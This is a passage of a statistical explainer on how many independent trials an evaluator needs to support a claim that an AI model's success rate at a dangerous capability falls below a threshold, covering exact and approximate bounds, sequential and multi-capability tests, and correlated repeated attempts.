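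Brown and colleagues describe sharp drops in coverage near zero for both the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals, but the drops have opposite implications for safety. In large tests, Wilson's two-sided coverage falls to about 84% when the true rate is 0.18/*n*. At that rate, a single success puts the whole interval above the true rate, so these misses make the model look too dangerous. Jeffreys coverage drops because the upper limit after zero successes is too low, which makes the model look too safe. Brown and colleagues replace that limit with 1 − (α/2)^(1/*n*), where α is the total allowed error rate. This is the upper limit of the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, the exact interval that they consider wasteful in general.

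With zero successes, the two-sided Wilson interval is narrower than the Clopper-Pearson interval up to 45 trials but slightly wider from 46 trials on, despite its reputation for being narrower. With no successes in 100 trials, the Wilson interval ends at 3.70% and the Clopper-Pearson interval at 3.62%. The one-sided Wilson bound, however, is always lower than the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound at zero successes.

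The reversal occurs because the bell curve fits differently at each confidence level. In a large test, a model whose true success rate equals the two-sided Wilson limit would have no successes about 2.1% of the time, within the 2.5% allowance. A model whose rate equals the one-sided Wilson bound would have none about 6.7% of the time, above the 5% allowance. Checking that the two-sided interval is cautious at zero successes therefore doesn't show that the one-sided bound is cautious too.

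Agresti and Min (2001) explain in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions* that the usual two-sided exact interval has some extra width because it combines two one-sided tests, each with half the error allowance, and that a single two-sided test would give a less conservative interval. This improvement does not apply to a one-sided upper bound, which already uses a single test with the full 5%.

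### The smallest test that clears a model

The difference matters most when an evaluator wants to run as few trials as possible. Suppose the threshold is 5% and the evaluator plans the smallest test in which a clean record would put the upper bound below it. The choice of method then determines both the size of the test and the chance that a model with a success rate of exactly 5% will pass:

| Method | Failures needed | Chance that a model at exactly 5% passes |
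|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 59 | 4.8% |
| Uniform prior | 58 | 5.1% |
| Wilson | 52 | 6.9% |
| Jeffreys prior | 38 | 14.2% |
| Textbook | 1 | 95% |

The uniform-prior bound is almost the same as the exact bound and exceeds the 5% error rate only slightly. The Wilson bound needs seven fewer trials than the exact bound but raises the risk of false clearance by more than a third. After 52 failures, the Wilson bound is 4.9%, while the exact bound is 5.6%. The Jeffreys bound nearly triples the false-clearance risk relative to the exact bound. The textbook formula would clear almost any model after a single failed attempt.

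The Wilson bound looks better in Liu and Kott's results than in this table. They evaluated one-sided bounds for tests of 30 trials and plotted lower bounds for success rates near 100%, which mirror upper bounds for rates near zero. In that region, the Wilson bound tends to cover the true rate more than 95% of the time, though it exceeds 95% by less than the Clopper-Pearson bound does.

Wilson's coverage is good on average, but it dips just above each value that the bound can take. For 52 trials, the lowest possible Wilson bound is 4.9%. The bound always covers a true rate just below that, but it misses a true rate of 5% whenever the model fails all 52 trials. An evaluator who picks the smallest number of trials that could bring the bound below the threshold puts the threshold just above the lowest possible bound, where coverage dips. The good average does not help there, because the evaluator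 has not picked the number of trials at random.

Some statisticians have designed approximate bounds specifically for one-sided use. Cai's bound, which Liu and Kott describe, corrects for the lopsided distribution of successes near zero. Liu and Kott judge it one of the two best methods they tested, along with their own, because its coverage is nearly always close to 95%. However, it has the same weakness when there are no successes. After 30 failures, Cai's upper bound is about 6.5%, while the exact bound is 9.5%. A model with a success rate just above 6.5% would fail all 30 trials about 13% of the time. With a 5% threshold, a model would pass under Cai's bound after failing all 40 of 40 trials, which a model with a success rate of exactly 5% would do 12.9% of the time.

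Another compromise, the mid-P version of Clopper-Pearson, counts only half the probability of the observed result. For a record with no successes, the equation becomes ½(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so the "95%" bound is the success rate at which a model would fail every trial 10% of the time. This is the exact 90% bound, which is 10.9% for the laboratory. When Liu and Kott tested the mid-P method, they used the ordinary Clopper-Pearson limit for records with no successes or no failures.

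### Guaranteed or average accuracy

Approximate intervals suit many evaluations. A developer that publishes error bars on dozens of benchmark scores may want them to be reasonably narrow and to contain the true rate about 95% of the time overall. Wilson intervals meet both aims well, and coverage of 93% for one score and 97% for another does little harm.

A decision to release a model without extra safeguards depends on one bound for one model, whose success rate may be close to the threshold. Bounds that are too high for other models don't make up for a bound that is too low for this one. The evaluator therefore needs the error limit to hold whatever the model's success rate is, and even Brown and colleagues allow an exact method in that situation. For a 5% threshold, this guarantee requires seven more trials than the Wilson bound, or about 13% more.

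The difference between a 4.8% and a 6.9% risk of false clearance may well be small compared with the error from weak elicitation or faulty scoring, and seven more trials can be expensive if an expert has to grade each one. An evaluator who is willing to accept a 7% risk can say so and report an exact bound at 93% confidence instead of a Wilson bound. With 52 failures, the exact bound is also just under 5%, and its stated confidence level matches the actual risk.

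The exact method's guarantee of at least 95% coverage still depends on independent trials. Liu and Kott warn that this guarantee is not always justified for data from complicated surveys.

### Computing the bound

SciPy, a free library for the Python programming language, computes the exact one-sided bound in one call:

```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest

successes, trials = 1, 20
result = binomtest(successes, trials, alternative="less")
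result.proportion_ci(0.95, method="exact").high    # 0.216
```

Setting `alternative="less"` gives the one-sided upper bound. Without it, SciPy returns a two-sided interval that ends at 24.9% for the same data. Bowyer and colleagues omit the argument in their published example code because they were computing two-sided intervals, so anyone who copies the code for a one-sided claim must add it. Replacing `"exact"` with `"wilson"` gives the Wilson bound.

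The evaluator should choose the method before running the test, as with the choice between one-sided and two-sided bounds, to avoid the temptation to try several and report the lowest. After 45 failures with no successes, for example, the Jeffreys bound is below 5% but the exact bound is 6.4%. Publishing the number of successes and trials next to the bound also helps, because readers can't tell from "below 5%, 95% confidence" whether the evaluator ran 38 trials or 59. If the report includes "0 of 38", they can work out that the exact bound is 7.6%.

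## How many independent trials does a claim below a threshold need?

The laboratory's 20 failures were too few for its 5% threshold, and the exact method would have required 59. The same reasoning gives the number for any threshold. A model whose success rate equals the threshold *p*₀ fails *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ. To keep the risk of false clearance at or below α, which is 5% at 95% confidence, the evaluator needs

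(1 − *p*₀)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*₀), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln α / ln(1 − *p*₀)

For a 5% threshold, this is −2.996 divided by −0.0513, or 58.4. The evaluator rounds up to 59, because a model with a success rate of exactly 5% would fail 58 trials in a row slightly more than 5% of the time.

| Threshold | Failures in a row, 95% confidence | Failures in a row, 99% confidence |
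|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

For a low threshold *p*₀, a claim at 95% confidence needs about 3/*p*₀ trials, which is the rule of three solved for *n*. At 99% confidence, it needs about 4.6/*p*₀ trials, or about 50% more. Lowering the threshold tenfold requires about ten times as many trials.

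Some fields accept much lower confidence. Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND study of self-driving cars, *Driving to Safety*, notes that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, 69 trials with no successes would be enough for a 1% threshold, but a model with a success rate of exactly 1% would pass half the time.

The formula also implies that a test needs more attempts than the use it is meant to cover. Showing that a model would succeed less than once in *N* attempts on average takes about 3*N* attempts with no successes. For example, ruling out a 1% success rate, which is one success per 100 attempts on average, takes about 300.

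### The chance that a safe model passes

These are the smallest tests that can support each claim, and they do so only if the model never succeeds. A model well below the threshold can still succeed occasionally. One with a 0.1% success rate has a 26% chance of at least one success in 299 trials. An evaluator who requires zero successes would then fail it, even though its rate is a tenth of the 1% threshold.

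The evaluator can reduce this risk by allowing a few successes in a longer test. For each number of allowed successes, the smallest valid test is the smallest *n* for which a model exactly at the threshold would produce that many successes or fewer at most 5% of the time. This uses the same sum as the Clopper-Pearson bound, now solved for *n* instead of *p*. For a 1% threshold, it gives these plans:

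| Successes allowed | Trials | Passes at a 0.1% rate | Passes at 0.2% | Passes at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 76% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 87% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 93% | 46% |

If a model's success rate is exactly 1%, each of the four plans clears it at most 5% of the time, so they protect equally well against false clearance at the threshold. The longer plans are more likely to clear models that are safely below the threshold. For a 5% threshold, the corresponding plans need 59, 93, 124 and 153 trials.

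The power of a test is the chance that it passes a model whose true success rate is below the threshold, and a power curve plots that chance against the true success rate. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests and power curves for this problem. Each row of the table gives three points on such a curve. The curve starts at 100% for a model that never succeeds and falls to about 5% at the threshold, so a model just under the threshold will nearly always fail under any of the plans.

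An evaluator therefore needs many more trials to recognise a model that is only moderately safe. Giving a model with a 0.5% success rate at least an 80% chance of passing under a 1% threshold takes about 1,940 trials, with up to 12 successes allowed. This is more than six times as many trials as the clean-record plan requires.

Failing a safe model can also do harm. Kalra and Paddock point out that rejecting a self-driving car that is better than human drivers could delay a technology that saves lives. An AI developer might similarly delay a safe model's release or add safeguards that block legitimate users. A developer that is confident its model never succeeds can use the 299-trial plan, but one that expects an occasional success should choose a plan that allows for it.

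### Choosing a plan

The evaluator has to choose four numbers before running any trial: the threshold, the confidence level, the number of trials and the number of successes allowed. Reliability engineers do the same when they test products, and ASTM's industrial standard *E3291 21* has symbols for all four, with product failures in place of a model's successes.

It helps to start by choosing a success rate low enough that the model should pass. Suppose the laboratory now has a 1% threshold and wants a model with a 0.1% rate to pass at least 90% of the time. In the table, 299 trials with no successes allowed would not achieve this, but 473 trials with one allowed would. For a 95% chance of passing, the laboratory would need the 628-trial plan. If it could run only 300 trials, it would have to accept that one safe model in four would fail, or choose a higher threshold and defend that choice.

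The effect of low power depends on a test's starting assumption. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for experiments on how much AI helps people do harmful things, recommends at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety. Such experiments usually start from the assumption that the AI gives no help, so low power makes a dangerous model more likely to pass. The test described here assumes that the model's rate is at or above the threshold, so low power makes a safe model more likely to fail. The 95% confidence level gives this test the protection against passing dangerous models that the framework seeks through 95% power.

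The framework also warns against treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. It recommends equivalence tests, which check whether the data show that any effect is within preset limits. The one-sided test against *p*₀ applies the same principle, because too few trials cannot show that a model's success rate is below *p*₀.

Writing the plan down in advance lets others check that the evaluator followed it. Kaur recommends publicly registering the harm categories, the rates the test should detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria before any release decision. A public plan can be a problem if it describes how to test for weapons knowledge, so *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that national AI safety institutes keep access-controlled registries and review the methods before data collection begins.

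### Adding trials after a success

Suppose the laboratory chooses the 299-trial plan and the model succeeds once. The exact upper bound is then 1.6%, above the 1% threshold. The laboratory notices that a 473-trial plan would have allowed one success, so it runs another 174 trials. The model fails them all, and the laboratory announces with 95% confidence that the model's success rate is below 1%.

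The announcement overstates the confidence. A model with a success rate of exactly 1% has a 5.0% chance of passing the original test. It also has a 15.0% chance of succeeding exactly once in the first 299 trials, and then a 17.4% chance of failing all of the next 174. This adds 2.6 percentage points, so the total risk of false clearance is 7.6%. If the laboratory would also continue to 628 trials after a second success, the risk would rise to 9.3%.

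An evaluator who kept extending the test in this way without limit would eventually clear a model with a true success rate of exactly 1%, because chance fluctuations would push the ordinary 95% bound below 1%. This might take an enormous number of trials.

The 473-trial plan is valid if the evaluator chooses it at the start, because the test then continues even if the first 299 trials produce no successes. Under the improvised procedure, the evaluator passes the model if there are no successes in the first 299 trials and extends the test to 473 only otherwise. A model that passes at 299 trials this way could still have two successes in the next 174 and fail the longer test.

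Restarting the count after each success is worse, because almost any model will eventually fail 299 times in a row. A model with a 1% success rate would do so after about 1,900 trials on average, and a model with a 2% rate after about 21,000. A reader who saw only the final 299 trials could not distinguish them from a clean test.

A developer has a legitimate reason to start again after changing the model, for example by retraining it to remove the ability, because the old trials no longer describe the new version. But if the retraining has no effect, each new test gives the model another chance to pass. A model whose success rate stays at exactly 1% through three rounds of the 299-trial test has a 14% chance of passing at least one of them. Reports should therefore include the earlier tests and what the developer changed after each.

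An evaluator can safely stop early once the remaining trials cannot change the verdict. Under the 473-trial plan, this happens at the second success, because the model can no longer pass. A model that succeeds 20% of the time would reach its second success after ten trials on average, so a long plan runs to its full length mainly for models that have a good chance of passing.

Evaluators can also plan an extension in advance. The encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* describes two-stage sampling, in which the tester runs a second stage only if the result of the first is unclear. For a 1% threshold, the laboratory could run 350 trials, clear the model if there were no successes, and fail it if there were two or more. After exactly one success, it would run 164 more trials and clear the model only if none succeeded.

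This plan's total risk of false clearance is just under 5%, even with the second route, because the first stage is longer than 299 trials. A model with a 0.1% success rate passes about 91% of the time, nearly as often as under the 473-trial plan, but needs only about 390 trials on average.

### A test that can stop at any trial

A sequential test lets the evaluator decide after every trial whether to clear the model, fail it or continue testing. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard method, the sequential probability ratio test, to test military equipment during the Second World War.

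The method compares two success rates, such as 1% and 0.1%. After each trial, the evaluator computes how many times more likely the whole record is at 0.1% than at 1%. This likelihood ratio starts at 1. A failure has probability 0.999 at the lower rate and 0.99 at the higher one, so each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Each success multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1, so it takes about 254 failures to offset one success.

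Suppose the evaluator clears the model when the ratio reaches 20 and fails it when the ratio falls to 0.08. Every record that leads to clearance is then at least 20 times more likely at 0.1% than at 1%. The probabilities of all those records at 0.1% can't add up to more than 1, so at 1% they can't add up to more than 1/20. This keeps the risk of false clearance at or below 5%. By the same reasoning, the test fails a model with a 0.1% success rate at most 8% of the time. (Wald's usual formula sets the upper limit slightly lower, at 18.4 for these error rates, but it is an approximation and can let the risk of false clearance slightly exceed 5%.)

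In practice, the evaluator can turn the ratio into a table of trial numbers before starting:

| Successes so far | Clear the model at trial | Fail the model if the latest success came at or before trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 332 | not applicable |
| 1 | 587 | never |
| 2 | 842 | 231 |
| 3 | 1,098 | 487 |

A model that succeeds at trial 100 and fails every later trial is cleared at trial 587. If it succeeds again at trial 200, the model fails the test, which ends there. If the second success comes at trial 400, the test continues until trial 842 unless there is a third success.

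With no successes, this test takes 332 trials, which is 33 more than the clean-record plan. No sequential method can clear a model before trial 299 and keep the same guarantee. A model with a success rate of exactly 1% fails all of its first 298 trials 5.004% of the time, so a rule that cleared models after 298 straight failures would exceed the 5% limit.

The sequential test needs fewer trials on average than a fixed plan that passes safe models equally often. For a model with a 0.1% success rate, the sequential test takes about 416 trials on average and passes the model about 97% of the time. The matching fixed plan takes 628 trials, so the sequential test uses about a third fewer. A model with a 1% success rate usually fails sooner, after roughly 230 trials on average.

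Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive a procedure based on Wald's test and report that it gives the same guarantees as a fixed test while using up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. If "truly absent" means that the model never succeeds, the comparison must be with a fixed test that allows some successes and is larger than the clean-record plan, because no valid method can use fewer trials than that plan for such a model.

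Some sequential tests run much longer than the average. A test can still be undecided after 1,000 trials if the model has three well-spaced successes, so an evaluator with a fixed budget needs to decide in advance what happens if the money runs out. The safe rule is to fail the model, or at least not to clear it. Sequential testing also requires scoring each attempt before deciding whether to run another. This is easy when a program can check for a captured flag, but awkward when experts take weeks to grade a batch of answers.

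### Several capabilities at once

Developers usually test for more than one dangerous capability. Suppose a developer tests for ten, each with a 1% threshold and 299 trials. If the model's true success rate is exactly 1% on all ten and the tests are independent, there is about a 40% chance that the model will wrongly pass at least one test.

The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error by the number of tests. With ten capabilities, each test may have a false-clearance risk of only 0.5%, and the formula becomes

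*n* ≥ ln 0.005 / ln 0.99 = 527.2

The laboratory therefore needs 528 failures in a row for each capability, or 5,280 in all, instead of 2,990. The chance of even one false clearance is then at most 5%, even if the tests' results are related.

This correction is appropriate if the laboratory clears each capability separately, for example by removing the biological safeguards when the model passes the biological test and the cyber safeguards when it passes the cyber test, because a single false clearance can cause harm. If the laboratory releases the model only when it passes all ten tests, 299 trials per test are enough. A model at or above the threshold on even one capability would have to pass the test for that capability to be released, and it would do so at most 5% of the time.

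However, a safe model can easily fail if it must pass all ten tests. A model with a 0.1% success rate on every capability has a 74% chance of passing one 299-trial test but only a 5% chance of passing all ten. With 528 trials per capability and no successes allowed, its chance of passing all ten falls to about 0.5%. The laboratory could instead allow up to three successes in 773 trials for each capability, which would give the model a 92% chance of passing all ten but require 7,730 trials in total.

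Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a Simes correction, which is less strict than Bonferroni's. In its standard form, the evaluator calculates, for each capability, the probability that a model at the threshold would have so few successes, then ranks these probabilities from lowest to highest. With ten capabilities, the lowest has to be at most 0.5%, or the second lowest at most 1%, and so on up to 5% for the highest. Meeting any one of these limits shows only that the model is below the threshold on at least one capability. Claims about particular capabilities need a further procedure built on the same limits. Unlike Bonferroni's method, the Simes method also requires the tests to be independent, or related in a way that does not raise its error rate above the intended level.

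*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* advises against strict corrections such as Bonferroni's because they can hide real risks, and recommends reporting corrected and uncorrected results together. This advice makes sense for experiments that look for evidence of harm, where a stricter standard makes harm harder to detect, but in a test that looks for evidence of safety, a stricter standard makes the model harder to clear. An evaluator who copies a correction from one kind of study to the other can therefore change which error the correction protects against.

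When trials of one capability are spread over several settings, they bound the average success rate, but the rate in one setting can be much higher. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski examine when a limited set of tests can support a guarantee for every setting at once. They find that the number of samples needed depends on a measure of how much the settings differ.

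### Where a threshold comes from

None of these formulas determines what *p*₀ should be. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that designing tests for the capability thresholds in safety policies takes an enormous amount of threat modelling, which means working out who might cause harm, how, and with what help.

A laboratory can derive the threshold from the amount of harm it is willing to accept. If it expects attackers to make 1,000 attempts in total and accepts one success on average, the threshold is 0.1%. Both inputs are uncertain. If attackers actually make 10,000 attempts, the threshold should have been 0.01%, and the required number of failures rises from 2,995 to 29,956.

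Another way is to compare the model with something people already accept. Kalra and Paddock use the fatality rate of human drivers, but they warn that even this well-measured figure changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A comparable figure for AI might be the rate at which attackers succeed with existing tools, which evaluators would have to measure and then update as the tools improved.

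The laboratory also can't be certain which success rate on its test corresponds to a given level of real-world danger. This is one reason to leave the large safety margin that *Safety Cases* recommends. If the laboratory thinks a 5% success rate would be dangerous, it might set *p*₀ at 1%. The clean-record plan would then need 299 trials instead of 59, all of them failures.

The stakes also affect how strong the evidence should be. Kaur derives the required strength from how bad each kind of error would be and what the evaluator believed before the test. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. It should then demand a result that is at least 100 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe.

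In Kaur's examples, a safe model has half the success rate of an unsafe one. Distinguishing 1% from 0.5% to this standard takes 915 trials with no successes, about three times the 299 needed to reject 1% at 95% confidence, because a model with a 0.5% success rate would not often have zero successes either. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05% takes 9,204 trials, and distinguishing 0.01% from 0.005% takes 92,097.

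### Thresholds that testing cannot reach

For some harms, even one success in a million attempts might be too many. Showing with 95% confidence that the success rate is below that threshold would take about 3 million trials with no successes. Kaur uses 100,000 trials as an illustrative limit on what is feasible, and even a threshold of one in 100,000 (0.001%) requires 299,572.

Kalra and Paddock faced this problem earlier when they asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. They treated each mile as a trial and used the formula above. With a threshold of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

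That figure assumes that the cars cause no deaths during the test. Kalra and Paddock also considered cars that would cause some deaths, but at a rate 20% lower than that of human drivers. These cars would have a 50% chance of passing at 95% confidence with a test of about 5 billion miles, and an 80% chance with about 11 billion miles. The same fleet would need more than 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, an 80% chance of passing would require 215 billion miles.

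The number of test miles needed depends on how rare the event is. Human drivers are involved in 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show a lower crash rate. The fleet could drive that far in about a month. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot use test-driving alone to show that their cars are safe with respect to deaths and injuries.

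Aircraft software has an even stricter standard. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this limit would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years. To support the claim that a system meets the limit at 95% confidence, the 10,000 copies would have to run for about 342 years without a failure.

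Butler and Finelli also looked at whether developers could test until the software failed, fix the fault, and use the trend in failure rates to predict the reliability of the final version. For one program, their model implied that developers would have to find and remove 23 faults, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Later work reached similar conclusions. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* argues that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level, but also recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate with such tests.

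AI evaluators have some advantages over these engineers. They can run many copies of a model in parallel, and an attempt that takes a person a week may take the model an hour. Butler and Finelli considered a similar speed-up for software. If testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure is 1.3 years for a system that receives one input per day, compared with 1.14 million years for one that receives ten per second. They cautioned that systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and that someone still has to determine whether each output is correct.

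Scoring can be the bottleneck for AI too. If an expert needs half an hour to grade each attempt, the 299 trials for a 1% threshold take about four weeks of full-time work. A 0.1% threshold takes about nine months, and a 0.01% threshold more than seven years. Kaur argues that for thresholds no feasible test can reach, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

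Thresholds of 1% to 5% are feasible if attempts take little time and compute, but the trials must be independent, and good test problems are scarce. A laboratory with 30 hacking tasks could make 300 attempts by running each task ten times. But if the model fails a task once, it may be very likely to fail the other nine attempts too.

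## Do repeated attempts at the same tasks count as separate trials?

If the model fails all ten attempts at each of the 30 hacking tasks, the laboratory can claim that the model's average success rate on those tasks is below 1%. It can't automatically claim the same about hacking tasks in general, because the 300 attempts may provide no more information about those than a single attempt at each of the 30 tasks would.

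### Three different success rates

The simplest claim is about one named task, such as breaking into a particular server. Under fixed test conditions, the model has one success rate on that server, and each attempt is an independent trial if nothing carries over from earlier ones. The evaluator therefore has to restore the server and clear the model's memory before each new attempt. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) add in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* that caching or gradual changes on the model provider's side would also break independence. If ten independent attempts all fail, the upper bound on the success rate for that server is 25.9%.

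A safety claim usually covers a whole class of tasks, such as attacking any server that an attacker might plausibly target. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population. On this view, each draw is one independent trial. A second attempt at the same task gives more information about that task but none about the tasks that were never drawn. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that an evaluator who knew the exact success rate on every task in the suite would still be uncertain about the average over the population.

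If a model fails every attempt at 20 sampled tasks, the 95% upper bound on its average success rate can be as high as 13.9%, however many times the evaluator repeated each task. A model that always solves 13.9% of such tasks (about one in seven) and never solves the rest would still fail every attempt 5% of the time.

The third quantity is the share of tasks that the model can ever do, which matters if an attacker can keep retrying. Each sampled task is again one trial, but its result depends on how many attempts the evaluator made. If 20 tasks fail ten times each, the share of tasks that the model would solve within ten attempts is at most 13.9%. The share it would solve within 100 attempts could be far larger. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that a fixed number of attempts per task cannot, in general, determine the share that a model would solve with many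 more. ("Pass@k" is the usual name for the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts.)

The paper gives an inequality that limits the share of tasks the model could solve with more attempts. In the example, the model would fail at least 86.1% of tasks ten times in a row, with 95% confidence. The share it would fail *k* times in a row is then at least 0.861 raised to the power *k*/10. The model could therefore solve up to 26% of tasks within 20 attempts, 53% within 50 and 78% within 100. For instance, a model with a 1% success rate on every task has a 13% chance of failing all 200 attempts, but it would solve about 63% of tasks given 100 attempts at each.

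### Twenty tasks, ten attempts each

Suppose an evaluator draws 20 hacking tasks at random from a large population, runs each ten times and sees no successes. What is the upper bound on the average success rate across that population?

If every task in the population has the same success rate, all 200 attempts are independent trials and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or 1.5%. If attempts at the same task always have the same result, the last nine attempts at each task add no information, so the evaluator has only 20 trials and the bound is 13.9%.

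In both cases, 1.5% is correct for the narrower claim about the average success rate over these 20 tasks, because the zero-success bound holds for an average even when the rates differ between tasks. The same record therefore supports a bound of 25.9% for any one task, 1.5% for the suite average, and somewhere between 1.5% and 13.9% for tasks of this kind in general. Readers can't tell which of these applies from a report that gives only "0 of 200".

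Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring this distinction. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent LeetCode programming problems. An interval that treated a model's 495 runs as independent was typically about half as wide as it should have been for performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for performance on those 99 problems.

Milletarì and Kundu show in a simulation that extra attempts at the same tasks do not remove the uncertainty from having few tasks. With 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the standard error was 7.3 percentage points when they accounted for attempts being grouped by task, but 2.5 points when they counted every attempt as a separate task. As they added attempts, up to 100 per task, the second figure kept shrinking, while the first still included the uncertainty from having only 20 tasks.

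### How alike are attempts at the same task?

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures where a suite lies between the two extremes:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and σ_w² is the average variance of single attempts at the same task. ρ is 0 if all tasks have the same rate, and 1 if the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others.

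Survey statisticians have a simple correction for such data, because people in the same village tend to resemble each other. They compute the design effect, which *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* defines as the variance of an estimate under the actual design divided by its variance under simple random sampling. With *m* attempts at each task, it is

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective number of trials. For the 20-by-10 test with ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 200 attempts count as about 105 trials and the bound is 2.8%. With ρ = 0.5, they count as about 36 trials and the bound is 7.9%.

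Repeated attempts at one task never count as more than 1/ρ independent trials, where ρ is the correlation between attempts. When ρ is 0.5, the limit is two trials. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 when language models rated the same items ten times, so the ten ratings counted as only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. For the model with the lowest correlation, doubling the ratings to twenty would have raised that number only from 1.81 to 1.89.

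### The beta-binomial bound

Kaur calls the design effect a first-order heuristic. It corrects the variance of an average, but a zero-success bound depends on the probability of seeing no successes at all, and the exact formula expects a whole number of trials instead of, say, 36.4. Kaur's preferred method is the beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean *p*. The two parameters of that distribution follow from *p* and ρ:

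α = *p*(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − *p*)(1 − ρ)/ρ

The chance that a randomly drawn task produces no success in *m* attempts is then

P₀ = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + *m*) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + *m*)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives this formula to explain how a model's score on a benchmark rises with repeated attempts. For the 20-by-10 test, the upper bound is the *p* at which P₀ multiplied by itself 20 times equals 0.05, so P₀ has to be 0.861. When ρ = 0.5, the formula reduces to a product of ten terms:

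(1 − *p*)(1 − *p*/2)(1 − *p*/3) … (1 − *p*/10) = 0.861

The solution is 5.0%, well below the 7.9% from the design effect. The next table compares the two methods at other correlations and includes a worst case, explained below.

| ρ | Design effect | Beta-binomial | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.3 | 5.4% | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
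| 0.7 | 10.4% | 7.3% | 10.2% |
| 0.9 | 12.7% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| 1 | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The beta-binomial bound is lower because the beta distribution includes some tasks with middling success rates. A task with a 20% success rate adds only a fifth as much to the average as a task that the model always solves, but ten attempts at it would produce at least one success 89% of the time. If the population contains many such tasks, seeing no successes is strong evidence that the average is low.

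The real population may contain few of them. For a given average and correlation, a clean record is most likely when the model can never do some tasks and has the same success rate on all the others. The last column gives the bound for this worst case, which is 7.5% at ρ = 0.5. An evaluator who reports 5.0% is relying on the beta shape to get the lower figure. The design effect gives a bound at least as high as the worst case throughout this table, but it can fall below it elsewhere. With 100 attempts per task and ρ = 0.5, the design effect gives 7.3%, while the worst case is still 7.5%.

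*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) provides some evidence for the beta shape. The paper fitted mixtures of up to four beta distributions to test results and used a standard statistical criterion to select the number. With five attempts at each of 3,600 graduate-level questions, a single beta distribution was selected for every model. But five attempts per question reveal little about the shape near zero, and none of the data came from tests of dangerous capabilities.

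### Why zero successes cannot reveal the correlation

The evaluator still needs a value for ρ but can't estimate it from a record with no successes. Every attempt failed, so the outcomes don't vary within or between tasks. Both estimated variances are zero, and the formula for ρ becomes zero divided by zero. The record is consistent with a population of equally hard tasks, but also with one that includes a few easy tasks.

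This also defeats the usual advice for language-model tests, which comes from Miller. He recommended clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, for questions that come in related groups. The method starts from the ordinary variance of the average and adds a term for every pair of scores in the same group:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − s̄)(*s*ⱼ − s̄)

SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are two scores from the same group, and s̄ is the average of all *n* scores. If scores within a group agree perfectly, each group counts as one observation. Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. But after zero successes, every score equals the average, so both standard errors are zero.

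In simulations of grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on clustered standard errors contained the true rate too rarely when there was little data. The method estimates the variation between groups from the sampled groups, then uses a normal approximation to calculate the interval, and both steps need many groups to be accurate.

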